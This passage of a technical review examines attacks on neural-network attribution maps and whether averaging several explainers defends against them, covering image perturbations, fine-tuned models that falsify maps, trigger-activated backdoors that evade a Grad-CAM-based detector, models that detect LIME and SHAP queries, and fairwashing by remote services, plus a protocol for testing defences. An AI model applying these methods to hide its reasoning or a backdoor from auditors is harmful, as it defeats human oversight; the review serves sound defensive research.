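| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.0027 |
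| Guided Backpropagation | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.0110 |
| LRP | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.0047 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.0102 |
| Mean of the first three | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.0013 |

The mean did better than every single explainer on both measures of similarity. The standard errors are at most 0.02, so chance in the choice of images doesn't explain the gap. On a third measure, mean squared error, the mean was barely better than the plain gradient (0.89 against 0.92 billionths), but this measure tracks visible changes poorly.

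In a second test, the attacker tried to remove the attribution scores from a central square covering a quarter of the image, so that nothing there would seem to matter to the network. The mean kept 14% of its original score in the square, compared with 6% for the plain gradient, 4% for Integrated Gradients, 2% for Guided Backpropagation and 1% for LRP.

Despite this result, the attack on the mean still mostly worked. The square's share of the ensemble map's total score fell from 37% to 5.1%. A map with its score spread evenly over the image would put 25% there, so the square was about a fifth as bright as it would be in that map. Someone reading the ensemble map would conclude that the centre of the picture hardly mattered, which is what the attacker wanted.

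In Rieger and Hansen's results, this attack moved the mean less than it moved single explainers. It still raised correlation by about two thirds to three quarters as much as the same kind of attack did against one explainer, and overlap by half to three fifths as much. These results don't fully support the claim in their abstract that with averaging "the network becomes robust against manipulation", and they concede in their appendix that the ensemble is not completely robust.

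### The attacks were not equally strong

Even the weaker claim is hard to judge, because Rieger and Hansen set no common limit on how much an attack could change an image, and the attack on the mean changed the images least (last column of the table). Based on the square roots of the values in that column, the typical change was 1.4 times as large in the attack on the plain gradient as in the attack on the mean, and 2.9 times as large in the attack on Guided Backpropagation.

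They read the small change as further support for the defence, because they think averaging removes weak points. But the change could equally be small because the attack on the mean was weaker. An attack that takes small steps or gets stuck early changes both the image and the map less.

A crude correction is to divide the rise in correlation by the typical change to the image. This gives 15.0 for the mean, 14.2 for the plain gradient, 11.8 for LRP, 8.1 for Integrated Gradients and 7.3 for Guided Backpropagation. By this measure, the mean was the easiest map to manipulate. If we use top-10% overlap instead of correlation, the mean ranks third at 6.7, behind the plain gradient at 7.7 and LRP at 7.1.

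This correction probably understates the mean's advantage. The attacks on single explainers got further toward the target, and because correlation can't go above 1, later progress likely requires more change to the image than early progress. But we can't tell from the published numbers how much of the mean's advantage would remain if every attack had changed the images by the same amount.

The maps may also have started at different correlations with their targets. The table gives only the rise in correlation, and a map that already resembles its target has less room to rise. For example, an ensemble map that started at 0.3 and rose by 0.54 would end at 0.84, as would a single explainer's map that started at 0.1 and rose by 0.74. These starting values are invented, because Rieger and Hansen don't publish the real ones. They also give no figures for how much the attacks changed the network's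 outputs.

For the mean, Rieger and Hansen used a learning rate of 0.001 and 1,500 steps, and they report no search for better settings. Such choices matter, as Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*. They tried three versions of one attack on undefended networks. The attacker wanted to change the prediction and turn the Grad-CAM map into a square. The simplest version, which pushed the network away from the correct class as hard as possible, succeeded in manipulating 23% of the maps. A version that aimed for the most likely wrong class succeeded with 99%.

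The simple version failed because its prediction term could grow without limit and outweigh the term for the map. A tester who tried only that version would have concluded that an undefended network was fairly robust.

Zhang and colleagues also had to adapt the standard attack to individual explainers. It often failed against RTS until they added a loss term for the network RTS uses to extract image features. For MASK, they had to alternate between updating the mask and updating the pixels. Attacking an ensemble may require several such adjustments at once, so the failure of an off-the-shelf attack is weak evidence that the ensemble is safe.

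It is also unclear how adding Grad-CAM, which Rieger and Hansen left out, would change the results. Grad-CAM alone offers little protection, at least on a small network with 32 × 32 images, where Hahnemann and colleagues' attack succeeded 99% of the time. Including it in the mean might still help if the changes that fool it differ from those that fool the other methods.

### How much harder a joint attack should be

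A simple model illustrates what an ensemble could gain. Suppose each member's map responds linearly to a small input change δ, and member j's progress towards the target map is uⱼ·δ, where uⱼ is a unit vector in input space. Moving one member by one unit then takes a change of length at least 1.

The mean of two members makes progress ((u₁ + u₂)/2)·δ. If the angle between the two directions is θ, the vector (u₁ + u₂)/2 has length cos(θ/2). The attacker does best by pushing along that vector, so moving the mean by one unit takes a change of length

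1 / cos(θ/2)

| Angle between the members' directions | Change needed to move the mean by one unit |
| --- | --- |
| 0° | 1.00 |
| 60° | 1.15 |
| 90° | 1.41 |
| 120° | 2.00 |
| 150° | 3.86 |
| 180° | impossible |

If the directions of the J members are at right angles to each other, their average has length 1/√J, so the attacker needs a change √J times as long. With three members, the change must be 1.73 times as long, and it would take a hundred members to make it ten times as long.

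In a space of 150,528 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a defender should expect the √J factor from unrelated members without any special design. To do much better, the defender needs members that conflict, with directions more than 90° apart.

The model also shows a danger in mixing strong and weak members. Suppose that two members have perpendicular directions but the second moves only a tenth as far for the same change:

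| What the attacker moves by one unit | Change needed |
| --- | --- |
| Member 1 alone | 1.00 |
| Member 2 alone | 10.00 |
| Both members | 10.05 |
| The mean of the two | 1.99 |

The attack on the mean that takes the least effort moves member 1 by 1.98 units and member 2 by 0.02. Averaging therefore wastes most of member 2's resistance, and a defender who could identify that member in advance would do better to use it alone. In practice, rescaling limits how far member 1 can overshoot. If the target map puts half its score in a region, member 1 can put all of its score there while member 2 puts none, but both members have to move if the target puts all its score there.

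Moving the ensemble's mean to the attacker's false map is never harder than moving every member there, because if every member matches that map, so does their mean. The identity behind Rieger and Hansen's averaging also applies to distances from the false map, so the mean is always at least as close to it as the members are on average.

This example is an illustration and doesn't predict how real networks behave, because maps respond linearly only to very small changes and an attack may cross thousands of creases. The result also depends on how the tester measures the size of a change. The figures above use its overall length, but many attacks limit the change to each pixel separately. If two equally sensitive members respond to entirely different pixels, their directions are perpendicular, but an attacker with a per-pixel limit can still attack both at full strength at once. Moving their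 mean then requires no larger a limit than moving one of them by the same amount.

A defender can measure the angles at the start of an attack. For each member, the defender computes the gradient of its distance to the target map with respect to the pixels, using a smoothed network as in the attack. The cosine between two members' gradients gives θ. This first check needs little compute, only one gradient per member and image. But the directions can change as the attack proceeds, so a large angle at the start doesn't guarantee resistance later.

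If the √3 estimate were right for Rieger and Hansen's three members, an attack on the mean would have to change an image about 1.7 times as much as an attack on a typical member to have the same effect. Their attack on the mean changed the images only 0.3 to 0.7 times as much as their attacks on single explainers, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the estimate.

### What published attacks cover

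Zhang and colleagues warned in 2018 that an attacker could optimise against every member of an ensemble, but left that attack to future work. Another experiment in the same paper shows why the warning deserves attention. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a detector called feature squeezing could catch their altered images. It simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and raises an alarm if the prediction changes. They then adapted the attack to the detector. For smoothing, they added a loss term that kept the prediction the same before and after. The table shows the share of altered images that the detector caught:

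| How the detector simplifies the image | Attack on MASK | Same, adapted to the detector | Attack on RTS | Same, adapted to the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer colours (2-bit) | 84.1% | 11.7% | 94.0% | 29.4% |
| Fewer colours (3-bit) | 89.2% | 35.9% | 88.3% | 13.9% |
| Local smoothing | 98.6% | 16.5% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 74.7% | 51.7% | 75.3% | 29.4% |

The extra goal had almost no effect on the false maps. For MASK, the average distance from the normal map stayed at 0.09, and for RTS it rose from 0.01 to 0.02. The attacker's task against a detector resembles the task against an ensemble, since both require one image to satisfy an additional condition. Here the attacker could vary the pixels enough to satisfy it.

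A brief search found no later work that attacks an ensemble of different explainers this way. Baniecki and Biecek's 2023 survey tabulates 25 papers on attacks and identifies none that targets a combined map. They explain the defence by saying that the attacker "targets only a single explanation method", which leaves out the case that Rieger and Hansen considered more challenging.

The word "joint" can be misleading in this literature because it often refers to fooling a classifier together with one explainer. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers* (2026) presents such an attack, which changes the prediction to a class the attacker chooses while keeping the map close to a chosen reference map.

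Rieger and Hansen tested only attacks that leave the model's prediction unchanged, so their results can't show whether an ensemble would expose an image manipulated to change the prediction while keeping the attribution map normal-looking.

### A more careful test of another defence

Hahnemann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology studied adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model and retrain it on the altered images. Their testing method avoids several problems in the earlier experiment, although the study doesn't involve ensembles.

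| | Rieger and Hansen | Hahnemann and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence | Mean of three explainers | Nine ways of retraining the network |
| Limit on the change to an image | No common limit | 8/255 of the pixel range per value, for every attack |
| Attack settings | One reported setting for the mean | A new search for every retrained network |
| Number of steps | 1,500, with no convergence check reported | 500, after checking when progress levels off |
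| Measure of success | Average rise in similarity to the target | Distance from the target and share of maps that people would call fooled |
| Data and network | 100 ImageNet images, VGG16 | CIFAR-10 test set, ResNet20 |
| Explainers | Four | Grad-CAM only |

In the check on the number of steps, the attack changed the prediction quickly but took at least 200 steps to bring the map as close to the target as it would get. Attacks on predictions often use far fewer steps, so a tester who copied such a setting would overestimate how well the maps resist manipulation.

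To decide when an attack has succeeded, Hahnemann and colleagues had seven people judge whether sample maps were close to the target, then chose the distance that best separated the maps judged close from the rest. For a square target, the threshold was a mean squared error of 0.084 on their scale, and the judges agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For a target that highlighted the left half of the image, kappa was only 0.45, so that threshold is less reliable. Neither threshold applies to maps that use another scale, so a tester using one has to repeat the exercise.

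Hahnemann and colleagues extended three standard training methods to also penalise changes in the attribution map, and included an existing method of the same type. They trained a model with each method on attacks that keep the prediction but turn the map into a square, then attacked it again with the same goal. Two of the four methods failed on more than 98% of images and a third on 69%, while the fourth failed on only 0.2%. Surprisingly, the standard methods, which don't take the map into account, reduced the rate to 0%. A defence built for a particular attack can therefore fail against a well-tuned version of it.

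Those standard methods reduced accuracy on ordinary images from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. An ensemble avoids that loss because it doesn't change the model. An auditor can therefore also use it to explain an existing model that can't be replaced with a retrained one.

The study also compared each network's maps of ordinary images before and after retraining, to detect any defence that makes the maps stable but useless.

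The KIT protocol also has gaps. All its attacks use gradients, and Hahnemann and colleagues used only small images and one fast explainer to limit computing time. The experiments still took about 16,320 hours on A100 graphics cards, much of it for retraining 435 networks and searching for attack settings for each. Testing an ensemble on a fixed network requires no retraining.

### What the scores can hide

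Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2024) that measures such as top-10% overlap exaggerate small movements in an attribution map because they require an exact pixel match. If a bright patch shifts by two pixels, the overlap can drop sharply even though a person sees no difference.

One proposed measure counts a top pixel as matched if a top pixel of the other map lies within w pixels of it in each direction. For a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet images with random noise, the ordinary overlap with the original map was 0.38 for the plain gradient and 0.26 for Integrated Gradients. With w = 3, the scores rose to 0.79 and 0.71. So ordinary overlap can make random noise look like a powerful attack.

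Strict overlap makes an attack look stronger than it is when a tester compares the attacked map with the original, but weaker when the comparison is with the target map, as it was in Rieger and Hansen's test. If their attack reproduced the target with a shift of a pixel or two, the overlap would be low even though a reader would be fully deceived. Some of the mean's advantage in overlap could come from this, and the published scores can't rule it out.

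The looser measure could score two unrelated maps close to 1. A window with w = 3 covers 49 pixels, so the windows around 1,000 scattered top pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an image. Any such score needs a control that compares maps of unrelated images in the same way.

Kamath and colleagues also ran a survey in which 70% of the responses supported their measure and 30% supported ordinary overlap. But they counted a response for ordinary overlap only if the participant preferred the original map to the altered one. Answers that the two maps were the same, or different but both relevant to the image, counted for the new measure, so the survey is weak evidence for it.

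As a second criticism, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Robustness* that a map should stay the same only when the model gives similar outputs for two inputs. If a small change to the image makes the model much less sure of its answer, a different map may be correct. When they added noise of up to ±0.05 per pixel value to copies of an image, the model misclassified about half of them. With noise of up to ±0.06, it misclassified 85%. The copies still looked similar in both cases.

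The proposed alternative generates images that look like the original and score within δ of it for the predicted class, then averages the distance between the maps. This measure ranked the explainers in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks. An older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on a well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on a badly trained one.

The idea is useful for testing an ensemble, but the limit in their examples is very loose. They use δ = 5 on the network's raw scores, before the step that turns them into probabilities. If the other classes' scores stay the same, a drop of 5 divides the odds of the predicted class by about 148, which could cut the model's confidence from 99.9% to 87%. The measure also averages over generated images, whereas an attacker looks for the single worst one. A tester can keep the idea but allow much less change in the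 output, since Dombrowski and colleagues' attacks typically changed it by only about a thousandth.

### Running a fair test

The following test compares an ensemble with each of the attribution methods it combines. It needs the model, about 100 images for the final results and another 20 for tuning the attack.

1. Set the same limits for every attack. Choose several maximum changes per pixel value, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, and one maximum change in the model's output. Run the test separately for an attacker who keeps the prediction and one who changes it.
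2. Choose several target maps. Zhang and colleagues used rectangles and circles at random positions, as well as real maps of other images. A target that resembles the original map makes the attack look better than it is.
3. Attack the ensemble with at least three losses: the distance of the ensemble map from the target, the average distance of the members, and the distance of the member that is furthest away. The first is the attacker's real goal. The other two are harder goals, but they can lead the search past places where the first gets stuck.
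4. Start from several points: the original image, a random point within the limit, images that already fool one member, and the sum of the separate attacks on all the members, scaled back to the limit.
5. Try several step sizes and several values of γ, the weight that balances the map against the prediction. Tune the attacks on single members just as carefully. Then run the best settings for longer and check that the results no longer improve.
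6. If the defence uses random noise or random baselines, average the loss over several fresh draws at each step, and judge the final image with new draws. The loss should contain only the map that the defender sees, unlike the adaptive attack on MeTFA, which also pulled on the undefended map.
7. Run an attack that doesn't use gradients. Baniecki and Biecek list two papers that attack explanations of image classifiers with genetic algorithms, which alter a set of candidate images at random, keep the best and repeat.
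8. For each image, keep the best result from any of these attacks, since a real attacker would do the same.

The seventh step, attacking without gradients, also checks the others. Such attacks should normally do worse because they have less information. If one does better, the gradients are probably a poor guide for the search, and the ensemble is less robust than the gradient attacks suggest. This can happen with median and rank rules, because ranks change only when two features swap places, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can use a smooth approximation during the search and then test the result on the real rule, as Dombrowski and colleagues did with softplus.

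LIME may be easier to attack with gradients than it looks. If the patches and the samples that turn them on or off stay fixed, and the linear fit doesn't select features, each LIME score is a fixed weighted sum of the model's outputs, which the attacker can differentiate. With a thousand samples, each step of the attack takes about a thousand forward and backward passes. Using a random subset takes less computation but gives a rougher gradient.

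The result should be a plot of the share of images fooled at each attack strength, with one line for the ensemble and one for each member. An image counts as fooled if the ensemble map falls within a threshold set by human judges and the attack stays within both limits. Random changes of the same size provide a control line.

The ensemble's line has to be compared with that of its most resistant member, because a defender could use that member alone. The horizontal distance between the two lines shows how much more an attacker has to change the image to reach the same success rate against the ensemble. The √J estimate describes the same quantity. For three members it is a factor of 1.73, so strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which double at each step, are too far apart to measure it well. Once the steep part of the lines is visible, it makes sense to test more strengths there.

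The curve should also approach 100% when the limit becomes very large. An attacker who may replace every pixel can submit the target photograph itself, or another image of the same class if the prediction must stay the same. If the success rate levels off at 60%, the attack is failing for some reason other than the limit, and its results at smaller limits can't be trusted either.

With 100 images, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the test can detect a large advantage but not a small one. Running all the attacks on the same images helps, because the tester can count the images on which the ensemble resisted the attack and its best member did not, and those on which the reverse happened.

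Testing an ensemble like Rieger and Hansen's takes a manageable amount of computing. With one attacker's goal and one target per image, three losses, four starting points and three combinations of step size and γ give 36 settings. Trying them all on 20 images takes 720 attacks. Tuning the attacks on the three members takes another 720, because each member needs only one loss and therefore 12 settings. The final runs on 100 images at five strengths take 500 attacks for the ensemble and 1,500 for its members. At 1,500 steps each, these 3,440 attacks take about 5.2 million steps, or three days on one graphics card running 20 steps per second. The gradient-free attacks add to this total, as do any extra targets or goals.

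## When the attacker controls the model

The attacks in the previous section changed the images but not the network. A company that trains its own model can change the network instead, and every attribution method in the ensemble then explains the altered network. This attacker doesn't have to hide any change to an image, and can adjust about 144 million weights in a network such as VGG19.

### Training a network to mislead one explainer

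Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took trained image classifiers and continued their training with an extra term in the loss:

L = L_C + λL_F

L_C is the usual classification loss, which preserves accuracy. L_F measures how far one explainer's maps are from what the attacker wants, and λ sets the balance between the two. The experiments covered three main goals. The first makes the map highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture shows. The second lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest, and the third moves the map's centre of gravity as far as possible.

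They targeted either LRP or Grad-CAM on three networks, then ran three explainers on 10,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the percentage of images on which each explainer counted as fooled, averaged here over the three networks. Like Grad-CAM's maps, the LRP and gradient maps come from a late layer of the network rather than from the pixels.

| Explainer in the training loss | Goal | Grad-CAM fooled | LRP fooled | Gradient fooled |
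| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | Highlight the frame | 26 | 66 | 79 |
| LRP | Hide the top pixels | 47 | 71 | 32 |
| LRP | Move the centre | 61 | 72 | 32 |
| Grad-CAM | Highlight the frame | 89 | 2 | 31 |
| Grad-CAM | Hide the top pixels | 98 | 13 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | Move the centre | 74 | 30 | 10 |

The networks' accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points. Training networks to distort LRP's maps often distorted Grad-CAM's too, but training them to distort Grad-CAM's maps mostly did not affect LRP's. Rieger and Hansen overstate this result when they cite it as showing that attacks on the weights "generalize to all the considered explanation methods". An ensemble of Grad-CAM and LRP would have kept part of the true map for most of the networks trained against Grad-CAM.

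The networks differ widely in ways the averages don't show. When the goal was to highlight the frame, DenseNet121's gradient map counted as fooled on about 90% of images, whichever explainer the training had targeted. Perhaps that map easily meets the threshold even without an attack, but we can't tell because the paper's table has no row for the unaltered networks.

In another experiment, Heo and colleagues used pictures containing both an elephant and a fire engine, and tried to swap the maps for the two classes. Training VGG19 to fool LRP swapped both the LRP and the Grad-CAM maps on at least 94% of 200 pictures. On ResNet50, the same training swapped the Grad-CAM maps on 75% to 91% of the pictures but the LRP maps on only about a third. An attack can therefore disrupt another explainer more than its intended target.

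The altered networks might have changed what they respond to, in which case the new maps would be correct. Heo and colleagues checked this on one DenseNet121 by disturbing parts of each image in the order given by the old map or the new one. Following the old map's order affected the altered network about as much as it had affected the original, while following the new map's order had less effect than a random order. So the altered network still responded to much the same parts of each image, and the new maps were wrong.

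The loss for each of these networks included only one explainer. An attacker who knows the ensemble can add a term for each member, or put the ensemble map in L_F. Heo and colleagues didn't try this, but it would probably work, since the single altered model in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* fooled three explainers at once.

### Why the data leave the gradient free

Suppose that two features are always equal in the data, so x₂ = x₁, and that the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. Its gradient is (1, 0). The attacker adds a term that is zero whenever the features are equal:

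f̃(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

Every output on the data stays the same, but the gradient is now (1 + c, −c). Setting c to −1 gives (0, 1), and setting it to −0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5). Only the sum of the two scores is fixed, because it measures how the output changes when both features change together, which is the only way they change in the data.

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that real inputs with D features lie on a surface with d dimensions, where d is much smaller than D. For any classifier and any target map, there is then another classifier that gives identical outputs on the surface and whose gradient map approximates the target. If all scores lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the mean squared error of that approximation is at most d/D. The attacker can set the gradient exactly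 in the D − d directions that leave the surface, so only the other d directions contribute error. For 784-pixel pictures of clothing, Anders and colleagues estimated the surface with 30 dimensions, which would give a bound of 0.04.

The theorem also covers the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of LRP. It guarantees that such a classifier exists, but not that training will produce it. In practice, Anders and colleagues came close by fine-tuning networks on three sets of small images until the maps showed the number 42. The structural similarity between the maps and this target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.5% to between 91.5% and 92.1%.

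The example pictures for the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients all come from one altered model. An ensemble of those three methods would have shown the false map. The tables list a separate model for LRP, so the experiments don't show one model fooling LRP and the gradient methods together.

They also give the example of a bank whose model weights gender at 0.9 and income at 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which is always 0.4 times income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. The added term is zero for every real applicant, so no one's result changes, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the total absolute weight falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

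Adding more explainers wouldn't help here. For a model this simple, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero and the theorem's version of LRP both give the same map as the gradient multiplied by the input. A linear fit to the score, as in C-LIME, recovers the same three weights. But an auditor could detect the manipulation by adding up the scores of features that depend on each other. For an applicant with an income of 0.5 on the model's scale, the gradient multiplied by the input gives 200.05 for income and −200 for taxes. Together they contribute 0.05, while gender contributes 0.9 in absolute value. Taking absolute values before combining the maps would remove this evidence.

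### Which members the change reaches

The attacker can choose how far from the data the change extends. In the two-feature example with c = −1, the altered model is f̃ = x₂, which differs from the original everywhere except on the data. To make a narrower change, the attacker can replace x₁ − x₂ in the added term with s × tanh((x₁ − x₂)/s), which has the same slope on the data but never exceeds s. The table uses s = 0.001 and the input (1, 1).

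| Explainer | Original model | Narrow change | Wide change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of standard deviation 0.1 | (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | (0, 1) |
| LIME, four on/off samples weighted equally | (1, 0) | (0.999, 0.001) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient projected onto the data | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

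Adding SmoothGrad or LIME to the ensemble helps against the narrow change, because both query the model at points away from the data. Neither helps against the wide change, but it is hard to call their explanations wrong, because the altered model does use x₂. If x₁ is an applicant's race and x₂ is a postcode that always reveals it, every explainer correctly shows that the model uses the postcode, but the decisions discriminate exactly as before.

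The last row of the table is Anders and colleagues' own defence, which removes the part of the gradient that the attacker controls, the part pointing away from the data. In their tests, the projected maps of the original and altered models looked similar, and the maps were considerably harder to manipulate even when the model was trained specifically to alter them. The method needs data to estimate the surface the data lie on, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards for CIFAR-10. It also can't distinguish between perfectly correlated features, so it splits the credit between them.

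The theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM. But the late-layer activations that real images produce may also lie on a surface with few dimensions, in which case a similar argument would apply.

There is some direct evidence that manipulating a model's input gradients can also damage other attribution maps. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) presents DiET, a method that adapts a model so that erasing irrelevant parts of an image doesn't affect its output. To test DiET, the researchers trained ResNet-18 networks whose input gradients pointed to an arbitrary patch in the top left corner. Accuracy was the same as with ordinary training. The extra loss term involved only the input gradient, yet the SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became "entirely uninterpretable".

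Heo and colleagues had found SmoothGrad much harder to manipulate. Top-5 accuracy (the share of images with the right class among the network's five best guesses) fell by around 10% before SmoothGrad's maps showed the frame convincingly. The two results are compatible, since ruining a map is easier than making it show something specific, and Bhalla and colleagues' tasks had far fewer classes than ImageNet's thousand. But a ruined map is enough for an attacker who only wants to hide evidence, and averaging three ruined maps doesn't recover the original.

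On one of their datasets, chest X-rays where the network relied on a small patch of noise, the explanations were already poor before any manipulation. SmoothGrad's overlap with that patch was 0.05 and Grad-CAM's was 0.00, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so manipulation could make them little worse. On a harder version of a digit-recognition task, the overlaps started at 0.25 and 0.30, so the drop after manipulation is more meaningful.

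Language models have the same weakness. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a text model with a second network that overwhelms its gradients without affecting its predictions. They could, for example, concentrate the gradients on words such as "the" and "of". The merged model produced misleading results in attribution maps and two other kinds of gradient-based analysis.

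### Backdoors that change the map only on a trigger

An altered model can also behave normally until an input contains a particular pattern. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, built such backdoors into a ResNet20 network for CIFAR-10. The trigger, a white square with a black border, covered 1.6% of the image. They fine-tuned the network to keep its original maps on ordinary images and to produce the attacker's map on images with the trigger.

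The experiments covered three explainers: the plain gradient, Grad-CAM, and a propagation method that uses LRP to weight the last layer's activations. In one version of the attack, the trigger changes the prediction to "automobile" and the explanation map to a square. In the other, it changes the prediction but keeps the original network's map, so that nothing looks unusual. With mean squared error as the distance between maps, the trigger changed the prediction on at least 99.8% of images in both versions. Accuracy on ordinary images was between 90.9% and 91.7%, compared with 91.9% before the attack.

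An attacker who controls the model can defeat defences that rely on one explainer. SentiNet, a backdoor detector, uses Grad-CAM to find suspicious patches. Classifiers trained on its measurements distinguished images with an ordinary trigger from clean images with at least 97% accuracy. When the backdoor also preserved the Grad-CAM map, their accuracy was at most 66.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

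Noppel and colleagues trained each altered model with only one explainer in the loss. When they ran the other explainers on it, they found that transfer of the attack "cannot be assumed out-of-the-box". Only Grad-CAM and the propagation method, which both use the last layer's activations, showed a mild tendency to fail together. Noppel and colleagues suggest that a consensus of several explainers might work as a defence. They also say that an attacker could put several explainers in the loss, but they leave that experiment to future work, so their results don't show how well a consensus would resist such an attack.

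An ensemble could help a defender who receives a model from someone else, provided that the backdoor targets only one of the combined attribution methods. Testing the ensemble on clean images wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the attribution maps change only when the trigger is present.

### Models that detect LIME and SHAP queries

The altered copies that LIME and SHAP send to the model often look unlike real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploited this by combining a detector with two models. Inputs that the detector classifies as real go to a biased model, and the rest go to a harmless one. The detector was a random forest of 100 decision trees, and the biased model used only race or gender.

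They tested this on three datasets about reoffending, violent crime and credit. With one harmless feature as the decoy, the attack moved the decoy into first place in LIME's ranking in 100%, 100% and 91% of cases. Against SHAP, it removed race or gender from first place in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. The models built against LIME made the same decisions as the biased model on all held-out data, while those built against SHAP agreed with it only 75% to 91% of the time. Models built against SHAP sometimes fooled LIME too, but models built against LIME didn't fool SHAP, so running both methods would catch an attacker who had prepared only for LIME.

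Adding the plain gradient could expose a neural version of this attack. The detector sends real inputs to the biased model, so the gradient there would show the influence of race. SmoothGrad is less reliable because its noisy copies may look as artificial as LIME's. The plain gradient wouldn't stop an attacker who also changes the slopes around the data, as Anders and colleagues did. No gradient method works on the models that Slack and colleagues built, because the outputs of decision trees change in steps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Slack and colleagues left gradient-based explainers to future work.

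### Asking a remote service for several explanations

An auditor often can't run the model at all, and receives only a decision and an explanation over the internet. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the service to a club bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and blames their shoes. Their attack has three steps:

1. The service makes its decision with the discriminatory model.
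2. It invents a legitimate model that gives the same decision for this one input.
3. It explains the invented model and returns that explanation with the real decision.

The second step is easy because, for a yes-or-no decision, exactly half of all possible legitimate models give the required answer for any one input. The auditor can't detect the lie from a single explanation, because a legitimate service could have returned the same one.

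Asking for five explainers instead of one doesn't change this, because the service can run all five honestly on the invented model, and their maps will agree as well as they would for any real model.

Explanations for several inputs are more useful because they can contradict each other. If two applicants have the same legitimate features but get different decisions, the service must have used something else. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a discriminatory model always has at least one such pair, so an auditor who could test every input would find it. As Baniecki and Biecek write, however, multiple explanations cannot, in theory, prevent a service from hiding its reasons.

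Finding one in practice can take many tries. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 networks on data about German loan applicants and swapped in other applicants' values for employment, age, foreign status, and sex and marital status. The decision changed in 4.25% of cases. They estimate that an auditor needs 160 pairs to be 99% sure of catching the service, although a constant 4.25% chance per pair would require only 107. Replacing one of these features at a time with a random value changed the decision in 8.1% of cases, but a service could recognise such artificial profiles, as Slack and colleagues' detector does. It could also limit how many questions each user may ask.

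Contradictions may be even rarer if the service explains all its decisions with one carefully chosen false model. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) studied simple, fair-looking models that imitate an unfair one. They found that these models could also justify unfair decisions about people outside the group used to build them. A false model built for one unfair system could even justify the decisions of another. They conclude that detection will be difficult in practice.

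An auditor who can send many queries and compute the maps independently is better placed, but still can't use gradients or activations and must rely on explainers such as LIME and SHAP. These use artificial queries that a model can learn to detect. If the auditor suspects discrimination, it makes more sense to use the queries to test realistic pairs of applicants who differ only in race, and to compare approval rates between groups. Comparing approval rates also works when the model uses a perfect stand-in for race, which changing only an applicant's race wouldn't reveal.

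Combining explainers is therefore the wrong defence against a model's owner who knows or can guess which explainers are combined, and against a remote service that produces its own explanations. It may still help against someone who tampered with a model to fool a single explainer. To benefit from this, an auditor should require a fixed copy of the model from the owner before disclosing which explainers the audit will use. Even then, the owner can train the model in advance to fool all the common explainers.

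## Checking that the combined map still describes the model

An ensemble map can be hard to manipulate and still be wrong about the model. Averaging also hides which member was right. Suppose two members give the scores (0.8, 0.2) and a third gives (0.2, 0.8). The mean is (0.6, 0.4), the same as if all three had given (0.6, 0.4). If only the third member described the model correctly, the ensemble map ranks the features in the wrong order, and a reader can't tell this from the map alone. A defender should therefore keep the members' maps, and also needs ways to check the combined map against the model.

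### One true map or several different questions

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging by supposing that each image has a "true" explanation, which every method estimates with some error. They scale all maps to the same total because they assume the methods are equally good estimators. On those assumptions, the differences between the maps are noise, which averaging reduces. But the algebraic identity behind this argument holds for any map put in place of the true one, so it isn't evidence that a true map exists.

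Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a reason to doubt that it does. They show that eight explainers, including the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LIME, all do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a linear model g to the network f around an input x₀ and returns its slopes. The fitted model is the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

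where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ measures how badly g matches f after that change. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise, Integrated Gradients shrinks the whole input by a random factor, and LIME switches features off. Some of the methods match the network's outputs and others its gradients. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and DeepLIFT don't fit this scheme.

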